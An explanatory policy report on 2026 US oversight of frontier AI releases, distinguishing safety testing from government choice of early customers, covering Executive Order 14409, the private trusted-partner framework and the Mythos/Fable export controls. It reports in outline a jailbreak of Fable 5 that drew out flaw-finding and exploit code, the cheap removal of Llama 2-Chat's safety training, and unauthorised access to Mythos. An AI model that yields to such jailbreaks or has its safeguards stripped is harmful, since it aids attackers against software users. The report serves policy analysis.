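# Separating safety review from customer selection in government oversight of frontier AI releases

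## What is the difference between testing a model and choosing who gets it first?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of its time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, points out that this standard changes over time. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field in the United States. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

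The best frontier models can find flaws in computer code that let an intruder in. Both people who repair software and people who break into it want that skill, so governments have begun to look at these models before the public gets them. A government can test a model, and it can also help decide which organisations receive it first. In June 2026 a single United States order, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), provided for both.

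Later that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew this distinction after the government asked his company to keep a new model, GPT-5.6, from the general public for a while. He wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as reported in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

### How a model reaches its users

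A developer can supply a model either by hosting it on computers the developer controls and letting customers send requests over the internet, or by publishing its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model independently.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what a host can still do after release: watch for abuse, limit the rate of use, cut off a customer, withdraw the model, or improve its safeguards (the refusals, classifiers and account checks that stop a model from helping with harmful requests). The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and whoever downloads it may be able to remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with public weights, for less than $200 of computing. A test of the original model is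 therefore weak evidence of how altered copies will behave.

Early access to a model is valuable only if the developer can exclude others, so most of the debate about first customers concerns hosted models. A developer could give the weights to a few firms under contract, but one leaked copy would end the restriction.

Staged release means supplying a model to a small group first and then to wider groups, up to general availability, when any ordinary customer can use it. In cybersecurity, the usual reason is to give defenders a head start, which is time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equal tool. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains that defenders might need one because their work takes longer, even if both sides get the same tool on the same day. An attacker has to find a flaw, build a way to exploit it and strike, while a defender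 has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and then wait for users to install it.

Landolt and colleagues model this as a game. The developer first decides how long defenders alone will have the new model, and then a defender and an attacker race over a set of flaws. Only a period of early access gives the defender better tools than the attacker, because immediate public release gives both the new model and a full embargo leaves both with the previous generation of tools. In the calibrated version of the game, early access gives the best result for both the defender and the developer. The calibration deserves some caution because the capability figures came from a panel of language models. The game also has only one defender, so it supports giving defenders the model first but doesn't address which defenders should get it.

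Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. Someone had to decide to include Mozilla among the early users. Staged release doesn't strictly require such a judgement, because a developer could fill the early places by lottery or in order of application.

### Four decisions that are easy to run together

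There are four decisions to make between finishing a model and giving it to its first outside user, and people tend to merge them in public debate. The Center for American Progress, for instance, describes a "de facto licensing system" in which the president determines what standards models must meet, who gets them early, and when the public may have them. A government could hold one of these powers without the others.

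| Decision | Evidence it needs | Form of the answer | Who could make it | Who gains or loses by an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation: does the model fall under review? | Computing power used in training; scores on capability tests | Yes or no | Legislature, regulator, security agency, developer | If the threshold is too low, developers of harmless models lose time. If it is too high, a dangerous model escapes scrutiny and the public bears the risk. |
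| Safety review: what can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Tests of the model, with its safeguards on and off | A report of findings | Government institute, developer, private auditor | A missed danger helps attackers. A false alarm costs the developer and its users. |
| Release decision: may the developer supply the model, when, and on what conditions? | The test report, plus a judgement of tolerable risk and of the cost of delay | Yes, no, or yes with conditions | Developer, regulator, minister | Too lax a decision harms the victims of misuse. Too strict a decision harms people the model would have helped, and favours rival developers. |
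| Customer selection: which organisations receive the model first? | Facts about the organisations | A list of names, or a rule for who qualifies | Developer, government, the two together, an independent body | Chosen firms gain on their competitors. Excluded organisations, and everyone who relies on them, stay exposed for longer. |

None of the following methods for designating a model requires identifying its customers. Designation has to happen early, often before anyone knows what a model can do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments therefore used training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, as a proxy for danger. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US order set one at 10^26. The June 2026 order relies instead on a classified test of cyber capability.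 Toh and Jain would assign a tier based on whichever of four indicators gives the strictest result: capability, autonomy, field of use, or declared purpose together with safety record. A moderately capable model that could acquire resources and start other agents would still move towards the top tier.

The main US body for safety review is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers also supply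 versions with weakened safeguards. Testers can use those versions to measure what a model can do separately from what its usual safeguards allow.

A developer can act on a review's findings without anyone issuing a permit. In Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*, Altman says that officials reviewing GPT-5.6 would find something, and OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was good. Even a compulsory review can carry no power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. The institute worries that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to keep up.

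The release decision adds to testing the power to block a model's release. Belfield sketches a "release gate" at which a regulator would review independent test results and either authorise deployment or demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. Once a model is authorised, its developer can sell it to anybody, so a government can make release decisions without ever seeing a list of customers. OpenAI has supported evaluation and disclosure but opposed approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. A person could object to required approval without objecting to the government picking customers, or the reverse.

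Customer selection means deciding which organisations get access to a model. They can be chosen individually or by a rule. During the GPT-5.6 preview, the government was to approve access "on a customer by customer basis", in the words of an Altman memo quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. With a rule such as "any operator of a regional power grid that has passed a security audit", the official who writes it may not know who will benefit. The terms of access can also vary. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide to giving defenders preferential access to AI, outlines a scheme in which makers of operating systems get a model with minimal safeguards, smaller security firms get a more limited version, and everyone else gets the ordinary one.

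A mistake in choosing who gets a model first can affect far more people than the applicants. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the early users in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, found that access let defenders remove flaws before attackers used them. Some of the benefit spread to other code, because researchers displaced by the model went to work on it. But the study also warns that if developers keep releasing first to selected firms in selected countries, the security of a country's software will depend partly on whether that country gets access.

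The release decision and customer selection together determine market access, meaning a developer's ability to supply a model and a customer's ability to obtain it. If the release decision allows supply only to trustworthy organisations, someone must then decide which organisations qualify, but that person need not be the official who attached the condition.

### Forty applicants for ten places

Take an invented case. A developer finishes a model that passes the capability threshold, and government testers examine it. Their report has three findings. The model discovers unknown flaws in widely used code. It can turn about half of them into working attacks. Its safeguards stop most harmful requests but give way to a skilled tester after two days of effort. On the strength of this, everyone agrees that the public should wait sixty days. The developer has the staff to support ten early customers,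 and forty organisations apply:

- eight makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud platforms
- six security companies that guard other firms' networks
- twelve hospitals, water utilities and grid operators
- nine teams of independent researchers and volunteer software maintainers
- five banks

One possible list has all eight software makers and two of the security companies, because fixing a flaw in a product protects everyone who uses it. Another has six of the hospitals and utilities, with four security companies to do the work for them, because a break-in there could kill people and these applicants have the fewest experts. A third has seven of the volunteer and research teams and three software makers, because much commercial software contains code that volunteers maintain. Nothing in the test report rules out any of these lists, or choosing by lottery instead.

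The report does have some bearing on the choice. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that a model good at discovering unknown flaws is more useful to people who write or study software than to a utility's incident-response team, which counts against the second list. But assessing the model is only the first step in the guide. The next steps are to set a goal and then to assess defenders by their criticality (how much depends on the organisation) and maturity (how secure it is and how well it could use the tool). Big software makers score high on both, while hospitals and utilities tend to be critical but immature. The guide would put both groups ahead of independent researchers, which counts against the third list.

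But according to the guide, large, capable firms have strong incentives to adopt such tools anyway, so early access may change less for software makers than for a water utility. Whether that outweighs the case for putting software makers first depends on how many people rely on each applicant, whether it has the staff to repair what it finds within sixty days, whether an intruder could steal its account, who owns it, and whether two applicants would search the same code.

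Testing measures how well a model finds and exploits flaws, but choosing who gets it first also depends on facts about the applicants, such as how many users they have and how quickly those users install patches. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the damage from a working attack in each round is d × (1 − c), where d is the harm if nobody has installed the patch and c is the share of users who have. That share grows at a steady rate once the patch ships. The model's ability to find and exploit flaws is represented by other terms. Suppose 10% of one applicant's users install a patch each week, compared with 2% of another's. Four weeks after both ship a patch, 40% of the first applicant's users are protected and only 8% of the second's. But if the second applicant has ten times as many users, its patch has protected twice as many people.

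### What "separation" could mean

This report examines the claim that a government that reviews a frontier model's safety should not choose the model's first customers as part of the same process. The example of the forty applicants supports one premise of this claim, that the test report doesn't determine which customers go first. It doesn't establish the claim itself, because the government might also have the facts the report lacks, such as intelligence on which utilities a foreign service is trying to enter.

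People who call for separation can also mean different arrangements. Some may want one agency to test the model and another to approve the ten customers. That keeps the testers from using places on the customer list to bargain, although two agencies that answer to the same president can still receive the same instruction.

Separating safety review from customer selection may mean using different criteria for each. A single agency could then do both, as long as it chose customers based on stated facts about the applicants and ignored, for example, how cooperative the developer had been during the tests. An outsider could check this only if the agency published its criteria and its reasons.

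Or separating the two may mean doing them at different times. The testers finish and sign their report before anyone opens the customers' applications, so a wish to get the model to a favoured customer, or to keep it from a disfavoured one, is less likely to influence the findings. The later choice of customers could still be as arbitrary as before.

Under the strictest separation, the government has no part in choosing customers. It could still test the model, and on some proposals it could block the release or require every early user to meet a security standard, but the developer or an independent body would choose those users. If the developer chooses, a private company holds the discretion instead of the government. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) raises this problem for closed models generally, where defence comes to depend on "a vendor's private allocation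 decisions".

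## What does the US order of June 2026 provide for testing and for early access?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 covers both testing and early access. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a secret test of how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for dealing with the companies that build the models.

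### Section 3, clause by clause

Clause (a) requires the departments to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, makes the determination. The wording is slightly unclear about whether the director decides only where the threshold lies or also which models have reached it. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to learn how close its model came to the threshold.

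The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered model. The clause also does not cover whether a model's safeguards work.

Under clause (b), the voluntary framework should let developers ask the government whether a model they are still building counts as a covered frontier model. It should also let them give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model before wider release.

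Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners", and the law firm Freshfields reads the clause the same way. Press accounts often describe the period instead as a month before public release, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) does. The order sets no length for the partners' early access. If a developer wants its first partners to start on 1 July, the government could have the model from 1 June, but general availability might come on 2 July or in December.

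The order doesn't specify what officials should do with the model during the 30 days. It lists protections for the developer, such as confidentiality and limits on use, but it requires no report and no particular test, and it attaches no consequence to a bad result. The order makes a full safety review possible, including attempts to get past the safeguards, but doesn't require one.

The last part of clause (b) combines safety review with customer selection by having the developer and the government choose partners together "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Strengthening infrastructure suggests water companies, hospitals and the firms that write their software, but promoting secure innovation could justify choosing almost any company with a competent security team. The order contains no criteria for choosing among applicants, no limit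 on their number, and no rule for what happens if the developer and the government disagree.

The section also doesn't separate the two jobs. The same departments design both under the same deadline, and officials can discuss a developer's partner list while they are still testing its model.

Section 2(c), earlier in the order, gives a better idea of whom the president wanted to help. It directs Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA, to make security tools easier to get for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". But the order doesn't make these organisations trusted partners or promise them early access to models.

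Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not change any powers agencies have under other laws, so it is narrower than the explicit prohibition Freshfields describes.

### Which agencies take part

The order divides the work among several bodies. The table includes the cybersecurity clearinghouse from section 2(d) because press reports later linked it to the choice of partners.

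| Body | Benchmark and framework (section 3) | Designation of covered models (section 3(a)) | Clearinghouse (section 2(d)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Joint lead | No named role | Leads |
| Department of War, through the NSA | Joint lead | NSA director decides | Consulted |
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Joint lead | Consulted | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted, on behalf of the White House chief of staff | Consulted | Consulted |
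| President's science and technology assistant | Consulted | Consulted | No named role |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted | No named role | No named role |

Commerce has the smallest role, although its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses CAISI, the government's main testing body for frontier models. The lead departments must consult Commerce through NIST, but the NSA director does not have to consult Commerce about designations, and the order does not mention CAISI by name.

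Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. That would make sense, since CAISI already tests for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, but the order doesn't require it. CAISI was also in a weak position. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that CAISI had no permanent legal standing and that its new director had taken over after his predecessor lasted four days.

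The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, may since have told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. The claim comes from *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, on the minor financial site ValueTheMarkets, and needs better confirmation. If it is right, outsiders will have much less information for judging the government's tests.

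### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, but he cancelled the signing. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reports that developers could have given the government access up to 90 days before wider release. This was voluntary too. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the period as "at least 90 days", but Gizmodo's report is based on a leaked copy of the order.

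SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, names Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, among the draft's opponents. OpenAI reportedly supported it. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, reposted by the University of Georgia, Trump then came to think enough of the industry would accept 30 days and gave his approval the night before the signing.

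Opponents complained of overregulation, so the final order cut the testers' time by two-thirds. It did not limit the partner stage that follows, which can delay general availability just as much.

### The framework that the White House kept private

When OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview in June at the government's request, it said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases" (Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026). The framework was supposed to provide that process. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been complete by the deadline.

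Under the order, the benchmark is classified but the framework is not. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that policymakers had expected to see details. An official told Axios that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. Forlini was less sure than the White House that the text was final, and people at the meeting discussed holding another event about it. She quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret,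 voluntary rules."

What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters after the briefing. Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, state of the art, and a risk to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
- The framework excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
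- During the 30-day review, only some employees can use a model. It stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who has used it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, rather than one office.
- Companies should submit versions close to the ones they plan to release.

If this account is accurate, the framework departs from the order in two ways. The order's threshold concerns cyber capability, while the framework's "national security risk" could include weapons, espionage or risks officials haven't yet identified. The framework also excludes open models, which the order does not.

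Customer selection works only for hosted models, so it makes sense to leave out open ones. Leaving them out of safety review is harder to justify, because a test before release may matter more when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

The access limits and logs mainly protect developers, whose unreleased models are valuable and easy to copy. They also make it possible to trace a leak. They don't show how officials reached a decision about partners, and involving several offices in the review could make it harder to tell who was responsible for that decision. Asking for near-final versions means the tests will cover something close to what customers get, but the developer will have less time to fix what the testers find.

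No public account explains how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. Axios could not establish who would qualify or whether foreign governments could (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond. Companies still want to join, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be among "the hottest tickets in corporate America".

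### Gold Eagle and the approval of partners

Section 2(d) directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), it collects reports of flaws found by AI tools, sorts out the duplicates and decides which are urgent. It then sends selected reports to an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where the people who found the flaws can coordinate with the companies that must fix them. A White House official told reporters that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would do some of the searching for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

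As described, Gold Eagle distributes information about flaws rather than access to models. A water company could receive a warning and a patch without using Mythos. But someone still has to decide who hears about a flaw first. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) points out that the launch announcement did not specify which infrastructure operators would see the findings or how long participants would withhold them from everyone else.

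Three days after the launch, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that the administration was deciding which companies and other organisations could have the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to one person, the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving access. Developers would need explicit government approval for the partners in a rollout. Until then, Anthropic had chosen its own partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen its own through a similar programme called Daybreak.

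A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

On Gold Eagle, the public documents fit the denial better. The White House's launch statement (2026) describes finding and fixing flaws and doesn't mention choosing a model's customers. K&L Gates concludes that Gold Eagle leaves the section 3 process unchanged. But section 3 provides for the government to help choose partners, so CNBC's sources could have described a real power and attributed it to the wrong programme. The denial doesn't settle this, because a company might decide the timing and scope of a release and still need an official's agreement to each partner.

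Quartz (2026) and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* both took the claim about Gold Eagle from CNBC, so it still rests on CNBC's anonymous sources.

### The Accord and the meeting of 3 December

The administration's autumn measures covered model safety and how companies check it. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The one-page Accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board.

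The Accord adds a kind of testing that does not involve choosing customers. Its auditors check whether a company's controls work, and Crowell & Moring's summary of the terms does not mention trusted partners. This check is weaker than a government test in one respect, because the company hires the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

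On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the chief technology officer of the Department of War and the head of the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The force could recommend changes to the June framework, but Crowell & Moring mention no role for it in testing models or selecting partners.

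Members of the administration's AI task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December, and CNA (2026) reports the dates they set. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have held the board committee's first meeting.

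The White House's account of the meeting, as CNA reports it, does not mention early access. The White House also appears not to have published the framework or a list of partners by then. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that a left-right coalition was calling for its release at about that time. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still not public on 13 October.

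### What legal force the arrangement has

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so the departments had to write the framework when Trump ordered it. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law. No act of Congress set up the framework or the trusted partner programme, and a later president could revoke the order without Congress.

Under Section 5, no one can use the order to sue the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, or turned down a hospital that every other expert would have put first, the developer or the hospital would have to sue under another law.

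The government can still pressure developers through its existing powers, which section 5 leaves intact. Commerce used one of these powers on 12 June, when it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Commerce has the smallest role of any department in the framework, but export controls are one of the strongest tools for making a developer comply.

Analysts disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* treats the order as a victory for people who want fast development and little regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an approval system that is involuntary in practice, and cites the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI as proof. The Center for American Progress agrees, and regards the export controls as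 an implicit threat to every other developer. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden describes the framework as voluntary but says it could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

The order's text supports CSIS's reading because it contains no penalty for refusing. But after 12 June, a developer deciding whether to refuse could not rule out losing the right to sell its model if it did. The critics' reading is therefore plausible, though the White House never announced that refusal would have this consequence.

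A developer's consent also justifies less in customer selection than in testing. The immediate burden of a test falls mostly on the developer, which spends time and risks exposing its secrets. But much of the burden of a partner list falls on the organisations that have to wait for access. They haven't consented, they can't read the criteria, and the order gives them no way to appeal.

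## What happened to the models released under government scrutiny in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, the US government intervened three times over who could use a frontier model. White House officials objected to an Anthropic plan, the Commerce Department then gave the company a legal order, and two White House offices later made a request to OpenAI. Officials didn't finish the framework until 3 August, so none of these cases shows how it works in practice. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month later.

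### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April. It judged the model too dangerous for general release and chose a limited group of organisations through Project Glasswing to try it on their own systems. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* puts the group at about 50, including operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies such as the NSA. Anthropic then proposed to add about 70 more, for a total of roughly 120 according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

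Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported on 1 May that government agencies had begun testing Mythos alongside other companies' best cyber models. But neither of the reasons reported in the press for opposing the expansion was a test result.

The objection became public on 29 April. In *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, Lowenkron and Anderson cite an unnamed official who said members of the administration had told Anthropic they disagreed with the plan. The Decoder describes the same response as a rejection, which is a stronger term because a company can ignore a disagreement. The reports don't mention any law that would have let the White House forbid the expansion.

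One reported reason was security. Lowenkron and Anderson write that a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Each new organisation brings more accounts that somebody could steal or misuse, so adding 70 would have increased that risk.

The other reason was computing power. Officials including David Sacks believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and they worried that more customers would leave too little for the government's use of Mythos. Anthropic had signed deals for more capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but it would take time to come online. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking to the government about bringing in more organisations. Without figures on capacity and use, outsiders can't tell who was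 right.

A shortage of computing power has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is, since a hospital with excellent security would use as much capacity as one with poor security. When the government raised this concern, it was acting as a customer that feared other customers would leave it with too little capacity.

The government was also at odds with Anthropic as a customer. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Yet by mid-April the White House was discussing how to deploy Mythos within the government, according to Axios (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026).

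It's unclear how long the objection stood or whether the 70 organisations ever received Mythos Preview. On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, which then became the subject of the argument.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

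The US government had already helped to test Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes thousands of hours of attempts by US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff to get past the model's safeguards. Techniques for getting past safeguards, called jailbreaks, can be narrow and unlock one particular behaviour, or universal and unlock a whole class of behaviours. The testers found no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic went ahead with the release. Up to this point, the company itself had made the release decision and chosen the first users of Mythos 5.

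At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, from a Bloomberg report). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

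#### The jailbreak report

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

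Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it by running the other models. The administration was objecting partly to Anthropic's conduct. Officials held that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A government could reasonably worry about a developer that dismisses warnings, even if this jailbreak was minor.

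Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

The Amazon report also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic had deliberately given Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and restricted who could use it instead. Officials may have distrusted some of those users. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes US concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If that is why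 the order covered Mythos 5, the government was objecting to Anthropic's choice of customers, which a better jailbreak defence wouldn't have addressed.

#### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence users in listed countries.

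US law also recognises a "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law can treat this as exporting it to the colleague's home country. The legal question was whether someone who types a prompt and reads the answer has received technology in this sense.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had said otherwise about cloud software in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014). Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar view, because users of Fable 5 never see its weights or source code.

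Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering an ordinary program. With a lot of effort, people can sometimes recover a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat releasing that version to a foreigner as a deemed export.

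The order was also much broader than the regulation behind it. The regulation concerns military intelligence in specific countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including, for example, a British nurse. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement that broad.

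House members also questioned the procedure, asking in a letter of 18 June whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, both of which they read the 2018 act as requiring (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law didn't require one, S&P Global (2026) reports. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down.

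#### Protest and partial return

At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to object, according to Combs. Kahn reported that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national security policy. Kahn also reported that Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising its product as something close to a weapon.

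In its statement of 12 June, the company supported a government power to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in law, but objected that this order didn't meet that standard. It warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a model.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the approved organisations were American, although foreign security teams had lost access too.

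The government had now approved a list of customers by name, but it's less clear who wrote it. Anthropic could have proposed the names from its Glasswing partners, or officials could have chosen them. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported the next day that it was unclear which companies the list would include.

The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, for selected organisations, while the public version stayed offline. That makes sense if the aim was to get defenders working again quickly. But the only published finding against either model was about Fable 5's safeguards, and it gave Lutnick no basis for choosing the hundred institutions in his annex.

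#### The end of the controls

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

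CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald reports that CAISI approved the new safeguards before the controls were lifted. If CAISI also considered the old safeguards strong, its findings give little support for the original shutdown.

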